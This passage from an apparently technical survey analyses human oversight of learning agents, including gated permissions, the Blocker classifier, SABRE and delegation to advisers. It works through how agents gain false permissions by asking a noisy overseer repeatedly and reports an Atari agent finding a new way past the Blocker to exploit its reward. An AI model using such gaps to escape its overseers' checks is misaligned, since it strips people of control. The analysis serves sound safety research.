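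A low average error rate is little assurance of safety when one mistake can be irreparable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Most learning theory adds up an agent's payoffs, so later successes can make up for earlier mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead treat the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that step, and multiply the payoffs together. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps has an excellent average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

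An average risk that shrinks towards zero may not be enough, because the total risk can still grow. Suppose an agent that will take T steps has a 1/√T risk of catastrophe on each. Over 10,000 steps, the risk per step is 1 per cent, which adds up to 100 expected catastrophes if the agent could continue after each one. Over a million steps, the risk per step falls to 0.1 per cent, but the expected total rises to 1,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* extra risk to approach zero.

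### Level-safety and gated exploration

Write κ(s, a) for the levels of autonomy that the agent's autonomy profile lists as permitted for action a in situation s. Basich and colleagues describe the overseer with a second list, κᴴ(s, a), which contains every level that the overseer would allow "with nonzero probability". The system is *level-safe* if

κ(s, a) ⊆ κᴴ(s, a) for every s and a.

In words, the agent has no permission that the overseer would never give.

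The agent adds permissions through gated exploration. It draws a level at random from those it already has and those next to them in the order of autonomy. If it already has the level it draws, nothing changes. Otherwise, it asks the overseer and adds the level to its profile only if the overseer says yes.

Proposition 2 of the 2022 article states that a system that starts out level-safe and follows this procedure will always remain level-safe. This is because the agent adds a level to the profile only if the overseer says yes to it. An overseer who says yes must have had a nonzero probability of allowing the level, so every added level is in κᴴ.

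The starting profile has to be level-safe too. In the navigation simulation, the car could initially use every level except the unsupervised one at intersections and blocked roads, so the proposition applies only if the overseer would allow all of those levels. Basich and colleagues recommend a tighter starting profile where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians or where visibility is poor.

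### When the overseer can say yes by mistake

Suppose the overseer believes that the robot should never open pull doors unsupervised, but says yes by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The probability of allowing that level is 0.05, which is above zero, so κᴴ includes it. If the overseer can make this mistake about any question, κᴴ includes every level for every action. Every profile is then level-safe, even one that lets the robot do anything. Proposition 2 remains true, but it no longer rules out any profile.

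Basich and colleagues don't draw this inference. Their definition of ε-consistency covers only the feedback signals, and they treat the levels that the overseer would allow as separate and fixed. They describe κᴴ as the overseer's belief about the agent's competence and say that the overseer will never allow a level outside it. We extend the noise assumption from the signals to the overseer's answers at the gate because the same person gives both, perhaps with the same two buttons.

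The guarantee requires an overseer who never approves a forbidden level, and a high ε doesn't ensure this. An overseer who is 0.999-consistent in the ground-truth sense may still approve one forbidden level in 1,000 by mistake. An overseer who never makes that mistake meets the requirement, even if they wrongly refuse half of the acceptable requests.

A weaker guarantee holds if we replace κᴴ with the levels that the overseer *should* allow. If each question about a forbidden level has a chance e of a mistaken yes, the probability of at least one false permission over n such questions is at most ne. To keep this bound to 1 per cent over 1,000 questions, e must be at most 1 in 100,000. This requirement is far stricter than anything in the simulations, and the kidney studies suggest that people don't meet it even on easy questions.

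### Mistaken approvals accumulate

In gated exploration, an approval is permanent, but a refusal leaves the profile unchanged, so the agent can draw the same level and ask again. The table shows the chance that an agent has obtained a false permission after asking about the same forbidden level several times, if the overseer's errors are independent.

| Times asked | 1 | 5 | 14 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
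| 5% chance of mistaken approval | 5% | 23% | 51% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 1% chance of mistaken approval | 1% | 5% | 13% | 39% | 63% |

If each request has a 5 per cent chance of mistaken approval, an agent that asks 14 times will more likely than not receive a false permission. An agent can ask repeatedly just because of how it explores. In the exploration method that Basich and colleagues used, a level's score falls to zero when the agent draws it and rises each time the agent draws a different one. A level that the overseer had refused would therefore gradually become a likely choice again.

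Independent errors are usually easier to handle, because the agent can ask several times and take the majority answer. Here the agent takes the most favourable answer instead, so asking repeatedly makes a wrong approval more likely. Repetition would not matter if the errors were persistent, because an overseer who was wrong about a forbidden level would approve it the first time, and one who was right could be asked 1,000 times without harm.

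Gated exploration, as defined, has no step for removing a permitted level. The planner can still stop using a level if its expected cost rises too high, which gives some protection at the supervised level, where overrides raise that cost. In the navigation simulation, however, the unsupervised level always appears to have the lowest expected cost, so no later feedback would lead the car to abandon it.

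### The gate in the simulations

In Basich and colleagues' simulations, the car could add the unsupervised level if the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in the navigation task or 0.05 in the overtaking task. This test is stricter than the yes-or-no question in the definition because it depends on a record of behaviour, so a single mistake isn't enough to add the level.

To estimate how much stricter it is, suppose the car starts, like the door robot, as if it had received one answer of each kind. After n supervised attempts without an override, its estimate of the override rate is 1/(n + 2). The estimate first drops below 0.15 after five attempts and below 0.05 after 19. An overseer who misses 10 per cent of the overrides they should make would miss the first five in a row only once in 100,000 times, but if asked a single question at a gate that should stay shut, they would open it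 one time in ten.

The stricter limit of 0.05 also produces more false refusals. A simulated overseer with a stated consistency of 0.8 overrides acceptable manoeuvres 10 per cent of the time. This rate meets the limit of 0.15 but not the limit of 0.05, so under the stricter limit the car would have to keep driving under supervision even where it drives well. Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning in the overtaking task to the stricter limit.

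A gate based on a low override rate counts a lack of overrides as approval, so the car can gain permission to drive unsupervised just because the person in it has stopped watching. A direct question at least requires the person to answer. The two gates fail in different ways, so a designer could reasonably require both a low override rate and an explicit yes. The simulations don't show how well the question would work, since no simulated overseer had to answer it.

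### Requiring more than one approval

The obvious remedy is to ask for several approvals before adding a permission. The table compares some rules for an overseer who makes independent errors 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the action is acceptable. Under the last two rules, the agent keeps asking until one answer is far enough ahead of the other, as in the stopping rule described earlier for Advise. The agent stops as soon as the result is settled, so the average number of questions depends on whether the action is acceptable.

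| Rule | Forbidden action passes | Acceptable action passes | Questions, forbidden action | Questions, acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 10% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Three approvals out of three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 97.2% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lead of three, either way | 0.14% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Lead of three to permit, two to refuse | 0.14% | 98.8% | 2.5 | 3.7 |

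Requiring three approvals out of three almost eliminates false permissions but refuses more than a quarter of acceptable actions. Requiring only two permits 28 times as many forbidden actions. The choice between the two rules depends on how much worse a false permission is than a false refusal. If half of the actions are forbidden, requiring all three approvals is better when a false permission does more than nine times as much harm as a false refusal. If only a tenth are forbidden, the factor rises to 81, because there are more acceptable actions for the stricter rule to refuse.

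The rules based on a lead avoid most of this trade-off. They require one extra question on average, but they permit an acceptable action nearly every time, and their rate of false permissions is about as low as that of the three-out-of-three rule. If a smaller lead is enough for refusal, the agent also gives up sooner on forbidden actions.

All these figures assume that the agent applies the rule once. If it may start a fresh vote after every refusal, the errors accumulate as before. With a majority of three, a false permission becomes more likely than not after 25 votes. The agent should therefore keep the old answers and add new ones to the same tally. Suppose it grants itself the permission only if approvals ever lead refusals by L. For a forbidden action, the chance that this *ever* happens, however many times the agent asks, is

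(e / (1 − e))^L.

With e = 0.1 and L = 3, the probability that an unacceptable action ever passes is 1/729, or about 0.14 per cent. It stays within this limit even if the agent asks every day for ten years, because refusals accumulate faster than mistaken approvals. An acceptable action will eventually pass, after 3.75 questions on average.

The rule depends on a good estimate of e. If the true error rate is 0.3, the same lead of three lets through 7.9 per cent of forbidden actions. Like a majority vote, the rule can't correct persistent errors.

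### Permissions that expire

Designers could also make permissions temporary. Suppose the robot asks about a forbidden level every morning, the overseer mistakenly approves 5 per cent of the time, and each answer lasts one day. The robot then has a false permission on 5 per cent of days. If permissions never expired, it would almost certainly have a false one within 100 days.

But expiry does not change the chance of *ever* having a false permission, which is still 99.4 per cent over those 100 days. Expiry helps when harm builds up with use, such as wear on a door hinge. If the robot could smash a glass door on its first attempt, a false permission that lasts only one day still gives it time to do so.

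The length of refusals also matters. Suppose approvals last ten days but the robot can ask again the morning after a refusal. On average it is refused for 19 days and then wrongly permitted for ten, so it has false permission on 34 per cent of days. If refusals also last ten days, the figure returns to 5 per cent. The robot then asks only ten times in 100 days, which cuts the chance of at least one false permission to 40 per cent and saves the overseer 90 interruptions. Lengthening refusals therefore helps more here than shortening approvals.

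Another option is to let the overseer withdraw a permission when they see the robot misuse it, which works only if someone is watching. Suppose a person watches a random one in ten of the robot's unsupervised actions and stops 90 per cent of the forbidden ones they see. The robot then completes about ten forbidden actions, on average, before it loses the permission. If the person watched every action, the robot would complete about one forbidden action for every nine false permissions. Random checks can limit prolonged misuse, but they are unlikely to prevent harm that the robot can do only once.

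### Choosing among permitted actions

So far we have looked at one forbidden action at a time, but an agent may have hundreds. Suppose there are 200, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false permission. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The damage from these errors depends on how the agent chooses. If the 200 actions are forbidden shortcuts on 200 different delivery routes, the overseer wrongly permits two on average, and the robot misbehaves on 1 per cent of its routes. If they are all shortcuts on the same route, each shorter than the acceptable way round, the same number of errors does more damage. The robot's planner takes the shortest permitted option, so one false permission is enough to make the robot use a forbidden shortcut on every trip, and 87 per cent of robots would do so.

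Forbidden actions often score well on the agent's objective. For example, an overseer may forbid a corridor because people with trolleys use it. If the robot's objective doesn't account for the trolleys, the corridor is just a shorter route, and the planner will favour the actions that the permissions were meant to exclude.

To keep the chance of any false permission among the 200 below 1 per cent, each would need a chance of at most 0.005 per cent. With e = 0.1, the robot would have to wait for a lead of five approvals instead of three, which raises the average number of questions for an acceptable action only from 3.75 to 6.25. This works only if the errors are independent.

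Saunders and colleagues encountered selection of this kind when they trained a classifier, the Blocker, to replace the person who watched the Atari games. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more by dying at a precise moment on the first level, because it then repeats part of that level instead of facing the harder second one. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to recognise this as a catastrophe, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

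The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Retraining itself could account for part of this twentyfold improvement, but the result suggests that a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm when an agent is searching for gaps. Even the lower rate amounts to about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

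### Learning to block what a person would block

Unlike a penalty for bad behaviour, the Blocker monitors the agent permanently. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes completely. In a shorter account of the work, Saunders and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops experiencing it. Further training on other experiences gradually erases what the agent learned, and it tries the catastrophic action again.

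To reduce false permissions, the researchers set the Blocker to block actions even when it estimated a fairly low probability of catastrophe, and accepted more false refusals. They suggest starting with a very strict threshold and relaxing it only until the agent can learn the task. In Pong, the resulting Blocker still worked when they paired it with an agent they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

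Their method has no term for the human's mistakes. It relies on the person to catch every catastrophic action during the hours of oversight. The researchers did the overseeing themselves and corrected labels afterwards. The method also needs examples of forbidden actions, which a careful agent rarely provides. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation and the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. At one attempt per 100,000 observations, it would have taken 110 days.

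### Labels that are always right

A person can also label actions as safe or unsafe between attempts, without watching the agent in real time. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proposes an algorithm for this called SABRE. The agent starts with a set of candidate safety rules, one of which is correct, and a policy known to be safe, such as staying still. It discards every rule that conflicts with a label. It follows only policies that are safe under every remaining rule, and requests labels only for actions that some of those rules classify as safe and others as unsafe.

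Under these assumptions, the agent is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, not just highly likely to avoid one. In a small simulated task with five steps per episode, Bennett and colleagues ran SABRE five times for 7,000 episodes each. It took no unsafe actions and requested labels for only about 0.2 per cent of the situations and actions it encountered. It ended with about the same reward as a standard algorithm that ignored safety and took many unsafe actions.

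This certainty holds only if every label is correct. Suppose a robot can safely push doors weighing up to 40 kilograms but doesn't know the limit. From correct labels, it has learned that the limit is between 30 and 60 kilograms. The overseer then mistakenly labels a 55-kilogram door safe. The robot discards every limit below 55 kilograms, including the true one. It now treats all doors between 40 and 55 kilograms as safe, and it won't ask about them again because every remaining limit allows them. Discarding limits this way lets SABRE learn from few labels, but it also spreads a mistake to doors the overseer has never judged.

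If the overseer made the opposite mistake and labelled a safe 20-kilogram door unsafe, no limit would fit all the labels, so the robot could at least tell that something was wrong. Bennett and colleagues treat a missing correct rule as a major limitation of their method, and a wrong label has the same effect as leaving that rule out from the start.

### Advisers who never make a fatal mistake

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can let an adviser act in its place. Some actions lead to a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. An agent without help cannot learn to avoid traps in every environment. For example, if one of two untried buttons leads to a trap and nothing shows which, the agent risks the trap by pressing either one.

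Kosoy calls an adviser *ε-sane* if, in every state, they never take an action that leads into a trap, and they have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. Here ε is a lower bound, as in the ground-truth definition of ε-consistency, but it can be very low. An adviser who takes a best action just over 1% of the time in each state is still ε-sane for ε = 0.01, provided that their other actions never lead into a trap.

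The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if the adviser has a nonzero probability of taking that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. Seeing the adviser take an action once eliminates every hypothesis under which the adviser would never take it.

This is the same test as in Basich and colleagues' Proposition 2, but it works here because Kosoy states the missing assumption that the adviser never takes a fatal action. Any action the adviser might take is therefore safe from traps. If the adviser could enter a trap even once in 1,000 times, a nonzero probability of taking an action would not show that the action is safe. The adviser would also do the damage themselves, because a delegated action has real effects, whereas a mistaken approval does no harm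 until the agent acts on it.

With a sane adviser, the agent gradually needs less help. Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, so planning 16 times as far ahead only doubles the bound. The bound is larger for an adviser who rarely takes the best action, because the agent must wait longer to see that action. The guarantee also has a small chance of failing, because the agent drops hypotheses that have become very improbable and may occasionally drop the true one.

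### Mentors whose mistakes the agent inherits

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's work, the agent can ask a person, called the mentor, for help, and the mentor shows which action they would take. The mentor may make fatal mistakes. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, so its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 36 per cent chance, the regret is only 0.01, although each will probably fail. The agent can therefore copy the mentor's mistakes without any regret.

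Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, so the same input always leads to the same action. In our terms, d = 0 and all errors are persistent. They also assume that the agent can use what the mentor would do in a similar situation. If the agent is in situation x and takes the action the mentor would take in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

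This second assumption rules out scattered errors. Suppose the mentor wrongly opens one pull door but correctly leaves an almost identical one alone. Copying the first action at the second door would be disastrous even though the distance between them is tiny, which breaks the assumption unless L is enormous. A mentor who is consistently wrong about a whole class of similar cases can still satisfy the assumption.

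Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone doesn't guarantee success. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly have avoided one. But their algorithm can learn the mentor's policy even when mistakes are fatal, as long as the policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. Its regret and its rate of asking both approach zero.

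*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to an agent that must earn reward as well as stay safe, in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the total reward the agent and the mentor earn when they start from the same state and act separately. Some earlier theory judges an agent only on how well it does in the states it reaches. By that standard, a robot that has fallen down the stairs performs perfectly from then on, because no action available to it at the bottom would be better.

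The agent's average regret again approaches zero, though possibly very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret takes 64 times as many steps when n is 2, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. As before, the mentor may be suboptimal, and the agent inherits their mistakes.

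None of these guarantees limits the harm from an overseer who nearly always approves the right actions but occasionally approves wrong ones. The table lists what each method assumes about the overseer.

| Method | What the person does | What the method assumes | Does it allow for a mistaken approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated exploration, Basich and colleagues | Answers requests for a new level | Never approves a forbidden level | No, if the guarantee is to mean anything |
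| Learned Blocker, Saunders and colleagues | Blocks catastrophic actions | Catches them all during oversight | Not in the method, but the researchers corrected labels by hand |
| SABRE, Bennett and colleagues | Labels actions safe or unsafe | Every label is correct | No |
| Delegation, Kosoy | Acts in the agent's place | Never enters a trap | Poor actions yes, fatal ones no |
| Avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Shows what they would do | Has a fixed policy that carries over to similar situations | Yes, if it is part of the policy, but the agent inherits it |
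| Reward without resets, Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Shows what they would do | Knowledge carries over to similar situations | Yes, measured against the mentor, and the agent inherits it |
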